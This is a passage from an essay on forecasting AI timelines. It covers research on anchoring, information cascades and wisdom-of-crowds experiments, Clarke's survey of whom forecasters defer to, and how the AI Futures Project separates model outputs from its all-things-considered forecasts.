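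Better-informed people have a similar difficulty judging what less-informed people would think. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, told some participants what companies had actually earned and asked them to estimate what people without that information had predicted. Their estimates leaned towards the actual earnings, even though they had a financial incentive to ignore that information. Trading in a market reduced the bias by about half. A forecaster reconstructing her independent impression has much the same task, because she must estimate what she would predict if she didn't know what others think.

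In both of these experiments, people knew or thought they knew the right answer. A crowd forecast is only an opinion, so it should be easier to set aside, but even numbers that carry no information can influence people. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman described spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asking what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. This effect, called anchoring, is perhaps the closest match for timelines, because forecasters also see a number before giving their own. They also have a good reason to take the crowd's number seriously. But few of the participants can have had a considered view about the United Nations, and someone who has spent months on AI timelines should be harder to influence.

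Jurors face an explicit version of this task when judges tell them to disregard evidence they have already heard. A 2006 meta-analysis by Nancy Steblay and colleagues combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. It found that inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts in the direction it pointed. Telling jurors to ignore the evidence didn't necessarily remove the effect, although they seemed to comply better when the judge explained the ruling. Forecasters can understand and agree with the reason for setting aside other people's views, which may make it easier for them than for jurors. But it may also be harder, because they think those views are informative and will soon use them in their all-things-considered forecast.

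In all of these experiments, people erred towards what they already knew. Impressions that people reconstruct after seeing a crowd forecast are therefore likely to be too close to it, though none of the experiments measures how much of the forecast remains in a reconstructed AI timeline.

### Holding both views at once

Some people have the more basic worry that the norm seems to require two conflicting beliefs. If a forecaster has concluded that the crowd is probably right, in what sense does she still think anything else? Barnett discusses the same problem for philosophers in *Philosophy Without Belief* (2019). He assumes, as Lewis also argues, that people should become less confident when equally trustworthy people disagree with them. Most philosophers would then have to stop believing their own controversial views, and it seems they could no longer sincerely defend them.

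Barnett answers that people can have a second attitude, which he calls an inclination. His example is Pat, who finds the arguments for physicalism (the view that everything is physical) convincing. Other philosophers then turn towards dualism, the view that the mind is something more. Pat has considered the new arguments and isn't impressed, but she respects her colleagues, so if she had to bet, she should bet on dualism. Barnett thinks she is still a physicalist. He compares this to a visual illusion in which two patches of the same grey look different even to viewers who know they are the same.

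An inclination in this sense is much the same as an independent impression, a judgement based on only part of one's evidence. "By my lights P, but I believe not-P" is then coherent, because the two halves rest on different evidence. It would be contradictory only if "by my lights P" were another way of asserting P. Similarly, a claim can be 70% likely given the arguments alone and 40% likely given the arguments plus the fact that most experts reject it.

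It also can't mean "I believe the arguments support P". In a logic problem, the problem settles the answer. If Ash thinks Violet's answer is probably right, she must also think the problem probably supports it, even though her own working still gives the opposite answer. This inference is less strict in forecasting, because good evidence can point to the wrong date. But when people who have seen the same evidence disagree with a forecaster, they give her some reason to think she has misread it. Her impression is therefore how the evidence strikes her, even if she suspects she has misread it.

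*Six Roles for Inclination* also rejects the idea that an inclination is whatever the person would have believed without the others. Suppose Ash panics when she works alone and never gets an answer. Without her teammates she would have had no belief about the answer, but she does have a view of the problem now. Similarly, many forecasters would never have thought about AGI if other people hadn't been talking about it, but they can still have independent impressions. On this account, their independent impressions are what they make of the arguments now, leaving aside who believes them.

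Leaving evidence out is harder to define than adding it, as Barnett acknowledges in a footnote. Probability theory has a standard rule for adding evidence, but many starting points can lead to the same final probability. If a forecaster now believes something at 60% (odds of 3 to 2) and knows that other people's opinions doubled her odds, she can halve them to 3 to 4 and recover an impression of 43%. If she never noticed how much those opinions moved her, she can't recover her impression from the 60% alone. She has to judge the arguments again, and hindsight bias and anchoring can distort that judgment.

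Someone can also have good reason to act on a view she thinks is probably wrong. Suppose Ash is on a five-person team that decides by majority vote. Her teammate Violet is right 90% of the time, Ash and the other three are each right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. If everyone votes for their own answer, the team is right about 93% of the time. If everyone copies Violet, it is right 90% of the time. With these exact figures, one teammate can copy Violet without changing the team's accuracy, but if two do, Violet's answer always wins and accuracy falls to 90%. Ash can therefore vote for her own answer even when she would bet on Violet's. If Violet were right 99% of the time and the others 60%, however, the team should follow Violet.

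### Choosing whom to trust

The separation can also fail because a forecaster's own impression affects how she defers to others. She often decides whose opinions to take seriously partly by looking at their arguments. Suppose her impression is 2045 and she knows of two experts, one who says 2033 and one who says 2051. If she trusts them equally, their average is 2042, and moving halfway towards it gives her 2043 or 2044. But if the second expert's arguments seem much better to her and she gives that expert four times the weight, the average becomes 2047 and she ends up at 2046. Her forecast is then later than her impression, because her view of the arguments counted once in her impression and again in the weights she gave the experts.

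Lewis's rule of thumb is meant to prevent this. People who follow it first identify the plausible class of experts on a question, then set aside their own view of the arguments and believe what the experts agree on. But identifying the experts also takes judgement. Expertise in building AI systems may not make AI researchers good at forecasting long-term trends, even though they seem the obvious class to ask about AI timelines. The choice between them, professional forecasters and economists who study technology depends partly on what kind of problem one thinks forecasting AI timelines is.

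A complete ban on considering the experts' arguments about the question itself is also hard to justify. If an expert's confused reasoning about computing trends in general is a reason to trust her less on timelines, the same confusion in her timeline argument should count too. But if this is allowed, people who dislike a consensus can always find fault with the reasoning behind it and dismiss everyone who disagrees with them. A forecaster can limit this by choosing her experts before she learns what they predict, or by explaining her choice in terms that someone with the opposite impression would accept. Even then, her independent impression will have some influence on her all-things-considered forecast, and two people who defer sincerely and know all the same opinions can still arrive at different forecasts.

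### Why timing matters

People can't fully set aside what they know, so an impression that a forecaster writes down before seeing other people's numbers is better evidence of her own judgement than one she reconstructs afterwards. In his comments on Clarke's post, Emrik said he thought it was often hard and confusing to keep independent impressions separate from all-things-considered forecasts, and warned that "they bleed into each other over time". A written number stays the same, and anyone can compare it with what the forecaster says later.

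A number written down early isn't necessarily independent. Ash's team considers a rule that everyone should vote for the answer they were most sure of at the start, but rejects it because a player might look at Violet's sheet before attempting the problem. Few AGI forecasters can have avoided other people's dates entirely, but they can record a number before they look up the latest crowd forecast or open a new report, and note which forecasts they already know. Platforms can help by hiding the crowd forecast until the forecaster has entered a number. Forecasters will have to revise their numbers as new evidence arrives. If they write down their reason each time, they and their readers can check whether the reason was an argument or somebody else's number.

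A reconstructed impression also distorts any forecast built on it. Suppose the forecaster from the opening example had an impression of 2045 but never wrote it down, and after seeing the crowd's 2033 she remembers it as 2042. Moving halfway towards the crowd now takes her to 2037 or 2038 instead of 2039. She has given the crowd nearly two-thirds of the weight, though she thinks she has given it half. If she explains exactly how she adjusted her forecast, a reader who undoes the adjustment will get 2042, and neither of them can tell that this is three years earlier than her original impression.

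## Experiments in which forecasters see or do not see each other's answers

A forecaster who can see other people's forecasts will usually be more accurate, so hiding them makes sense only if people who see one another's forecasts defer in ways that make the combined forecast worse. Experimenters have tested whether this happens using draws from urns, questions about Switzerland and forecasts of company earnings. The results depend on who can see whose answers and when.

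### Cascades in the laboratory

The cascade models predict that people will ignore their own evidence after a few others have agreed. *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) tested this with a game in which participants guessed which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each participant saw a private draw from the urn, then announced a guess in turn, and earned money for a correct one. Cascades formed in most rounds where the early guesses gave people good reason to start one.

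Even so, people don't follow others as readily as they should. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments of this kind, which gave him enough data to estimate how often following others would have been right in each situation. Someone who only wants to be right should go against her own evidence when it is more likely to be wrong than right. The average participant did so only when it was more than twice as likely to be wrong as right.

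Suppose everyone's evidence is right 60% of the time. The first two people follow their own evidence and say yes, but the third person's evidence points to no. One yes cancels out her evidence, and the other makes yes 60% likely, or odds of 1.5 to 1. She should say yes, but the average participant in her position would say no. That mistake would reveal her evidence to everyone after her and keep a cascade from starting at that point.

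These mistakes cost participants money. Weizsäcker found that when following others was the better choice, participants earned 53% of what they could have, only slightly more than by choosing at random. In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on his paper, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) object that he used the data to estimate some odds that the participants already knew, such as how reliable a draw was. His test could therefore find mistakes where there were none.

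If forecasters also follow others too little, the norm matters less, because their published numbers will already be close to their independent impressions. But the experimenters gave every participant a private draw, whereas Clarke suspected that most people who quote an AI timeline have never formed an impression of their own, and so would have no evidence of their own to overweight.

### Estimating quantities in groups

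Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich six questions with numerical answers, such as how long the border between Switzerland and Italy is. The students were in groups of 12, but each sat alone in a cubicle and answered every question in five rounds. On two questions they never saw anyone else's answers, on two they saw the group's average after each round, and on two they saw everybody's answers from all earlier rounds. They earned money in every round for coming close to the truth and nothing for agreeing with each other.

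When students could see others' answers, their own answers converged, but the group's combined estimate hardly improved. The calculation with ten forecasters would lead us to expect this, since the spread there also narrowed without a matching gain in accuracy. The true figure also ended up nearer the edge of the range of answers. For example, a reader might need the middle four of the 12 answers to enclose the true figure when students had no information about others' answers, and about the middle six when they did. Students who saw others' answers nevertheless became more confident than those who didn't.

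Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They asked people to estimate quantities such as the number of calories in food, and randomly assigned them to answer alone, in a decentralised network where everyone's answers had about equal influence, or in a centralised network where one person's answers influenced everybody else. After people saw each other's answers, the group's estimate became more accurate in the decentralised networks and less accurate in the centralised ones.

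The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because a group's average can improve while its members become far too confident in it. Lorenz's students saw either the whole group's average or everyone's answers, so their groups were also decentralised, and the error of their combined estimate fell slightly. Lorenz and colleagues stressed the loss of diversity and the growth in confidence, while Becker and colleagues stressed the accuracy of the average.

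Whether the average improves depends partly on who changes their mind. Suppose three forecasters say 2036, 2045 and 2054, which averages 2045, and AGI will arrive in 2035. If all three move halfway towards the average, it stays at 2045. If the forecaster who said 2036 refuses to move, the average falls to 2043 or 2044, which is closer to the truth. If the one who said 2054 refuses instead, it rises to 2046 or 2047. So when everyone has equal influence, the average improves if the people nearest the truth are the most stubborn. In a centralised network, the group moves towards the forecast of the person at the centre, whether or not it is accurate.

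The effect of social influence also depends on how the first answers are distributed. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four earlier experiments with 2,885 participants in 99 groups. They model the group's estimate as a mixture of one person's answer and the plain average of everybody's, the same formula as in the example where nine forecasters move towards the first. Centralised influence made the group's estimate worse when the first answers roughly followed a bell curve, but better when a few answers were far too high, as often happens when people guess quantities.

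In an extreme case, nine forecasters say 2035 and a tenth says 2535, so the average is 2085. If half the weight goes to one forecaster chosen at random, that person will usually be one of the nine, and the average falls to 2060. But the median is already 2035, so a platform that reports medians is protected from the outlier without having to give anyone extra influence.

Lorenz's data have the same skew. Switzerland registered 198 murders in 2006, and the median first answer was 170, but a few huge guesses raised the average to 838. Lorenz and colleagues therefore judged the groups by the geometric mean, which gives extreme answers less weight. But they had shown students the ordinary average, which tended to be much too high, while most of the students' own answers were too low. They suggest that seeing the high average pulled the groups up towards the truth, which would explain why the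 combined estimate improved. An earlier modelling paper, *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), concludes that it makes no sense to ask whether social influence is good or bad for crowds in general, because the effect depends on the crowd's initial diversity and accuracy.

### Earnings forecasts on Estimize

The most relevant experiment took place on Estimize, a website where anyone can forecast companies' quarterly earnings per share. About a third of the users studied worked in finance, and the rest included students and people from other industries. The site publishes the average of all users' forecasts. Until late 2015, users could see this average and each other's forecasts before entering their own.

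In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) first used the site's logs to see which users had viewed the page showing others' forecasts. Their data cover 2,516 users and 2,147 earnings announcements between March 2012 and March 2015. On a typical announcement, a little over a third of the forecasts came from users who had spent more than five seconds on that page. These users gave less weight to their own information, and their forecasts were more accurate by up to 0.7 cents per share.

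However, the crowd forecast was worse when more people had looked at others' forecasts. Da and Huang estimate that it would be 3.8 cents less accurate if everyone looked than if nobody did, a large difference given that the median error was three cents. For each earnings announcement, they also compared the average forecast of those who had looked with the average of those who hadn't. The average of those who hadn't looked was closer to the actual earnings 59% of the time.

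Individuals can improve while the crowd gets worse because of an identity that holds for any set of numbers:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − diversity

Diversity here is the average squared distance between the forecasts and their average. Suppose three forecasters have the impressions that AGI will arrive in 2030, 2040 and 2050, and it arrives in 2042. The table shows what happens if the second and third forecasters each move halfway towards the first.

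| | Forecasts | Average squared error of individuals | Diversity | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2030, 2040, 2050 | 71 | 67 | 4 |
| After | 2030, 2035, 2040 | 66 | 17 | 49 |

The individuals become slightly more accurate on average, but the error in the average of their answers grows from two years to seven. On Estimize, too, people who had seen others' forecasts made less diverse forecasts, and the loss of diversity outweighed the gain in individual accuracy.

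It's impossible to tell from the logs whether looking caused any of this, since people with little information of their own may have been the ones who chose to look. So Da and Huang ran experiments with the company in the second and third quarters of 2015. For randomly chosen stocks, the site hid the crowd forecast and all individual forecasts from randomly chosen users until they had entered a number. Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours by another user who could see everything. They kept the 103 announcements that had at least 15 pairs.

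The users who could see everything were individually more accurate by about 0.2 cents, and their forecasts were about 11% less spread out. But the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate on 62 of the 103 announcements. Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001 for this result. That seems to be a mistake, because a simple one-sided test on 62 out of 103 gives about 0.02. This is still reasonable evidence that the blind forecasts made a better crowd forecast, but it is much weaker than the published p-value would be.

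The blind users could still see the average forecast of Wall Street analysts, which Estimize left on the page so that nobody would have to guess in complete ignorance. The experiment therefore tested the effect of hiding other users' forecasts from people who could see the analysts' average. Someone forecasting AI timelines who knows several famous forecasts but hasn't looked at a platform's current figure is in much the same position.

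Estimize users also gave their own information too much weight, as Weizsäcker's participants did. Looking at others' forecasts reduced this tendency but did not eliminate it, so users who looked would have made their own forecasts more accurate by deferring more. Yet even this limited deference made the crowd's average forecast worse.

Users deferred more when the visible forecasts included some from influential users, whom Da and Huang identified mainly by how often others viewed their pages. Influential users' mistakes also persisted in the final crowd forecast, which tended to be less accurate when a company's share price was falling but influential users had forecast earnings above the crowd's figure. Da and Huang contradict themselves on whether influential users forecast better than others. But they report that a user's past accuracy had no effect on their main measure of influence,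 so users apparently did not choose whom to follow based on accuracy.

WashU's *Research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019), an article from the university where Huang works, quotes Estimize's blog: "We were floored by the results." The company was convinced, and from November 2015 it hid other users' forecasts from everyone at first. A product description by the data company FactSet (2018) describes access to other people's estimates as users' reward for contributing their own.

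After the change, the crowd forecast beat the Wall Street average 64% of the time, up from 57% for the same 1,641 stocks before the experiments. The improvement was smaller for stocks with more than 30 forecasts, and could have been chance. The site changed for everyone at once, so there was no comparison group, and something else may have improved the forecasts over the same period. The randomised experiment is better evidence that hiding forecasts helped.

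### Answering in turn

Hiding the forecasts on Estimize modestly improved the crowd's estimate. The cascade models suggest that visible answers can do more damage when people choose between two options. Frey and van de Rijt (2021), in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, asked people one after another which of two answers was right. Only some could see how many earlier participants had chosen each answer. Those who saw the counts were right more often individually, but the majority answer in their groups was wrong more often.

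An appendix by Frey and van de Rijt compares the two conditions session by session on 25 questions. In the first four sessions, majorities of people who saw the counts were right 78 times out of 100, while majorities of people who answered independently were right 91 times. One later session was a tie, and the independent majorities did better in all the others.

Frey and van de Rijt then ran a larger version online to see whether longer sequences of respondents would correct early mistakes. According to the European University Institute's summary, *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*, 100 people answered each question. The group eventually recovered from a bad start on easy questions, but on difficult ones a wrong early majority remained after all 100 had answered.

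Frey and van de Rijt contrast this with earlier experiments in which everyone voted independently, then saw the other votes and could revise their own. In those experiments, seeing the votes made the majority more accurate. When everyone votes first, each person's evidence reaches the group before anyone can defer. So a group can gain from showing people each other's answers if it collects independent answers first.

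### Two answers from the same person

Estimize's pilot experiment came close to collecting both an independent impression and an all-things-considered forecast from each user. As soon as users entered a blind forecast, the site showed them everyone else's forecasts and let them revise their own. About half revised within ten minutes. For each of 13 companies, Da and Huang could compare the average of the blind forecasts with the average of the same users' final forecasts, including a blind forecast in both averages if the user didn't revise it.

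The blind average was more accurate than the revised average for ten companies and less accurate for two, with one tie. Most of the differences were tiny. Apple counted as a win for the blind forecasts because the blind average missed the actual earnings by 7.44 cents a share and the revised average by 7.45. The difference was much larger for one of the two losses, the drug company Gilead, where revising cut the error from 53.4 cents to 50.5. The total error across all 13 companies was almost the same before and after revision.

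Da and Huang's analysis of how far people moved helps to explain this. On average, users who revised their forecasts moved about 53% of the way from their blind forecast to the existing crowd forecast, close to the deference weight of 0.5 used in earlier examples. Moves of that size bring the forecasts closer together but, as with Adam and Beatrice, leave the average unchanged if the upward and downward moves cancel out.

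The individual forecasts, however, improved after revision for ten of the 13 companies. This fits Aird's and Lewis's advice to publish the unadjusted number but act on the adjusted one.

Having both numbers may also show which forecasters are better informed, because a reader can see how much each person changed their answer. The final numbers alone don't show this. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes improving a group's estimate by using differences in how strongly its members resist one another's influence. *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* cites earlier work in which choosing the predictions of people who resisted influence made the group more accurate.

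*Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory* (Kariv, 2004) reports an experiment that measured participants' beliefs as well as their choices. When ten people in a row make the same choice, the tenth may be ignoring her own evidence, which is a cascade, or she may still be willing to choose differently if her evidence is strong enough. The experiment used participants' beliefs to tell these cases apart, since choices alone can't. Whether later participants would do better if they could see those beliefs is a different question.

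None of these experiments tests the two-number norm. The blind forecasts on Estimize were the users' best forecasts given what they could see, including the Wall Street average. Nobody asked users to leave out other people's opinions, and no experiment gave readers both numbers with labels to find out whether they would use them properly. A direct test could give one group of readers only the all-things-considered forecasts, another only the independent impressions, and a third both, and then compare the readers' own forecasts. It would also have to compare impressions that people recorded before seeing other people's forecasts with ones they reconstructed afterwards.

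### From company earnings to AI timelines

Hiding forecasts helped Estimize because its users knew different things. Some may have worked for the companies or bought their products, and Da and Huang argue that such useful private information was lost when users saw other people's forecasts first. People who forecast AGI mostly draw on published trends and arguments, although employees of AI companies know some things that outsiders don't.

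The more evidence forecasters share, the less they gain from forecasting without seeing each other's answers. In the example of ten forecasters, having nine of them move halfway towards the first raised the typical error of the average by 80%. If shared evidence already gives their impressions a correlation of 0.25, the same deference raises the error by only 23%. Forecasters of AI timelines share evidence, so preventing a given amount of deference should improve the crowd's accuracy by less than it would if their impressions were independent.

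Participants in most of these experiments also didn't see the reasons behind each other's estimates. Lorenz's students, for example, saw only numbers. People who disagree about AGI can explain their reasoning, and a good argument may correct a mistake that a list of dates would not. Almaatouq and colleagues mention follow-up work by Becker and others on why open discussion sometimes produces better estimates than exchanging numbers and sometimes worse ones. They treat open discussion as a form of centralised influence, because talkative or persuasive people can dominate it. Influence may be similarly centralised in a debate where a few long reports get most of the attention.

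A more serious difference is that AGI forecasts resolve late, which makes deference more dangerous. Estimize users learn every quarter how well they did, so they have some basis for deciding when to trust themselves, while AGI forecasters may wait decades. The benefit that Becker and colleagues found in decentralised networks is hard to count on here, because nobody can yet check whether the most stubborn forecasters are also the most accurate. AI timelines also look more like Frey and van de Rijt's difficult questions, on which early majorities persisted, than like their easy ones. However, AGI forecasters get new public evidence as AI systems are released, which the participants in that experiment didn't.

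Forecasts of AI may affect the outcome they predict. Lorenz and colleagues raise this problem for climate change and elections, where a prediction can lead people to behave differently. If short timelines persuade investors to spend more on AI, or persuade governments to slow it down, the forecasts will have changed the date they were meant to predict. Forecasts of company earnings can also affect the outcome, but much less, and estimates of the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006 can't affect it at all.

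Estimize can collect new blind forecasts every quarter because every quarter brings a new question, but a question about the date of AGI stays open for years, and each forecaster can answer it blind only once. Seeing other people's answers may have the most effect the first time. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six estimated proportions over three rounds. Their median error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after they first saw the others' answers, and then only to 9.8 after they saw them again. If AI forecasters respond similarly, hiding the crowd forecast from someone who saw it last month will achieve little. Platforms would gain more by collecting blind forecasts when a question is new and by asking new questions about particular milestones that have no crowd forecast yet.

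## What the record of AI timeline discussion shows

The experiments measure how deference affects a crowd, but they can't show how much people defer when they discuss AGI. The survey Clarke attached to his post offers some evidence on that.

### Whom people said they followed

In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong answered a survey about whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines (Clarke 2023, *Deference on AI timelines*). The two most common answers were Ajeya Cotra and the respondents themselves, meaning their own independent impressions. Each of these came up at least twice as often as any of the others.

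The next four were Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who joined OpenAI that year; Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher; Eliezer Yudkowsky; and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Respondents named each of them roughly twice as often as anyone ranked lower. Clarke also scored the answers by giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, which changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

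Some of these people hold similar views because they rely on similar assumptions or arguments. Clarke and his collaborators therefore also counted the answers by cluster, one of which combined Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the bio anchors report. A respondent who listed all three people may have heard largely one line of argument.

The answers support Clarke's suspicion that a few people had a lot of influence. They give less support to his suspicion that hardly anyone had an independent impression, since more respondents named themselves than he expected. But the survey asked only for a ranking. Someone who put herself first and Cotra second might have given Cotra 40% of the weight or 5%, so nobody's deference weight can be worked out from the answers. Clarke also warned that the respondents were self-selected and probably weren't typical even of forum users, and that they may have disagreed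 about what counts as deferring and what counts as having an impression.

One reader suggested that the results showed whom people claim to defer to, which may differ from whom they actually defer to. Having one's own view is respectable in these communities, and people may not like admitting, even anonymously, that they have none. A reader on LessWrong thought they might have written "inside view" on the form when they really had confusion, disagreements with other people's methods, and intuitions picked up from the people around them. Cotra's dates of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's five or seven years had "trickled down" to them, although they would have given those forecasts less weight if they had been seeing them for the first time. This is one person's recollection, but it describes how a survey like this could undercount deference.

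Clarke gave another reason to expect an undercount. Some of the less popular people whom respondents named probably deferred to Cotra or the others. If a respondent defers to a friend who defers to Cotra, the survey records only the friend.

Other groups may have followed different people. A commenter pointed out that Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, had given less weight to Cotra and more to Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety. The survey is also four years old, and respondents filled it in before OpenAI released GPT-4, so it can't show whom people follow today.

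### Model outputs and medians at the AI Futures Project

Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems automate AI research and soon become far more capable than people. Kokotajlo and a co-author, Eli Lifland, have since published several forecasts for the same milestone, some taken from their models and some reflecting what they actually expect.

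*AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) introduced the group's current model, which predicts when AI will reach certain milestones. One is the automated coder, an AI so useful for programming that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. A later milestone, which the group treats as AGI, is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

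The model first relied mainly on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests the length of tasks AI systems can complete, based on the time a skilled person needs. It extends the trend until AI can handle tasks long enough for it to count as an automated coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland each put in their own estimates, so the model produces a different date for each.

The table lists these dates beside what they call their all-things-considered medians. Its sources are Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*; Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*; and comments in which the AI Futures Project gave the April model dates. "About" marks a date calculated from the gap Lifland reported.

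| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Model output | All-things-considered median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2027 and 2028 (two versions) | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Late 2029 |
| January 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | About the second half of 2030 | Early 2032 |
| January 2026 | Lifland | AGI | About mid-2036 | January 2035 |
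| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | June 2028 | Mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | November 2029 | Mid-2030 |

The April model dates come from setting every input to its median. The result can differ from the median of many simulations, so small gaps in those rows may not mean much.

Lifland expects coding milestones later than the model predicts, mainly because he thinks the model may be wrong in ways he hasn't noticed. In April 2025 he forecast 2030 for the superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone from the group's earlier model. He allowed for the chance that the model left out factors or used a poor framework, and gave some weight to other models and rules of thumb. The group later found mistakes in the earlier model, which had ignored diminishing returns to software research and had a bug that made partly automated research look faster than it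 should have.

In January 2026, Lifland's date for AGI was earlier than the model's. The model doesn't include the automation of hardware research or of the wider economy, and he thinks both would shorten the time between an automated coder and AGI. Reporting only that he adjusts the model by a year and a half would hide that he moves the automated coder date later and the AGI date earlier.

Kokotajlo's medians match the model's, but he also weighed other considerations. In December 2025, his intuition pointed to earlier dates than the model did. He decided his intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model, but still gave the intuition some weight. His private information also pointed to somewhat earlier dates, while a general wish to err on the side of caution pointed to later ones. He left the median where it was, so comparing only the medians would not reveal that he widened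 the distribution on both sides, including a 6% chance that AGI still wouldn't exist in 2050.

The group's next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), gives similar reasons. In August, Kokotajlo set his date for the automated coder one month earlier than the model's. Lifland again set his later than the model's, but he made a smaller adjustment than he had to the 2025 model's date because he considers the new model better tested. Brendan Halstead, publishing his own forecasts for the first time, found the model too confident. He lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its chance of nearly 90% by January 2035 to 80%.

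### Three layers in a forecast

A forecaster with a model has three numbers to keep apart: the model's output (2040 in the earlier example), her own impression after correcting that output (2045), and her all-things-considered forecast after deferring to others (2039). Under Aird's norm, people report the difference between the second and the third, which can be mistaken for the difference between the first and the third.

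In January, Lifland and colleagues explained that their all-things-considered forecasts include adjustments "on top of the outputs" of their models. They didn't mention other people's opinions in that definition. Nearly all the adjustments they describe, such as allowing for bugs or for hardware research, would belong in an independent impression under Aird's definition. So the published pairs of forecasts mostly show how the forecasters' own judgement differs from their models' outputs.

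They also contain some deference. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that some researchers at AI companies expected automated AI research even sooner than the group did. The group gave these opinions a little weight but pointed out that many other researchers expect it later. They argued that these opinions mattered because, if nobody at the companies thought an automated coder possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it. The group published no forecast without this adjustment, so readers can't tell how much difference it made.

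There was deference inside the model, too. For the August update the group added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the method tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes that it keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now and 20 for an automated coder. In the simple version of the calculation,

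time to automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(20 − 1)/(2 − 1)] ≈ 4.25 × doubling time

Surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, after a correction for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo used five months because he was "partly deferring" to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the doubling time was longer. With a five-month doubling time, the automated coder arrives about 21 months after the update, in May 2028. With 3.5 months, it arrives about 15 months after, in November 2027. Kokotajlo didn't say what figure he would have used on his own. If it was 3.5 months, deference made this estimate about half a year later.

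Kokotajlo's model output already reflects deference to other people's opinions through one of its inputs, and that deference made his timeline longer. His all-things-considered median is one month earlier than the output because he compared actual progress with the *AI 2027* scenario. Someone who mistook the output for his independent impression would attribute that month to other people's opinions and wrongly conclude that those opinions hardly affected him and made his timeline slightly shorter.

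It also leads to double counting. A reader who averages Kokotajlo's August forecast with Lifland's counts Lifland's opinion about the doubling time once in Lifland's forecast and again, in part, in Kokotajlo's. Adam and Beatrice's forecasts have the same problem, except that here the overlap is in a single input. The group deserves credit for disclosing the overlap, since most readers of a spreadsheet wouldn't otherwise know about it.

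The August forecasts also differ from the number a person would bet on because they are conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. They leave out, for example, the chance that a government slows it down. Lifland and colleagues admitted that their earlier documents had implied the opposite, though some of the group had in practice assumed no slowdown. Someone who expects new regulation should therefore move these dates later before betting on them, whatever she thinks of the forecasters' judgement.

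### What newspapers made of the numbers

In January 2026, Lifland and colleagues published a list of mistakes that several news outlets had made when covering the group's new model in the weeks after its release. *The Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* implied that the group had been confident that AI would reach some major milestone in 2027. The group had never claimed this and had stressed its uncertainty several times in *AI 2027*.

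The year in the title of *AI 2027* wasn't the group's median. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By publication Kokotajlo's median had moved later, but the whole team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it. At the launch, one of the co-authors wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

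Other mistakes came from comparing different statistics. *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared the old most likely year with the new model's date at median inputs. The *Post* also compared it with Kokotajlo's new median. The most likely year is often earlier than the median in these forecasts, because AGI could take many decades longer than expected but can't arrive before today, so comparing the two tends to exaggerate any delay. Kokotajlo's AGI median moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. Measuring from 2027, the old most likely year, makes it three and a half.

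The same four outlets also treated the date on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although the site had calculated it from Lifland's inputs. A note on the page explained this, but the group has since changed the default to Kokotajlo's inputs.

Publishing several numbers clearly contributed to the last two kinds of mistake, because readers can confuse a median with a most likely year, or one author's date with another's, only when there is more than one date. The presentation also mattered. The group's members conceded that they hadn't reported the old medians or the new most likely year very prominently, so a reporter who wanted to compare the same measure over time had to search for the figures. Other readers had also told the group that the changes were hard to follow.

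But journalists could have made the most serious mistake, thinking the group was confident in 2027, just as easily if the group had published only the date on the cover. A prominent median might have prevented it. The coverage doesn't show whether readers can tell an independent impression from an all-things-considered forecast, because the group hadn't published both.

### How far others say deference moves them

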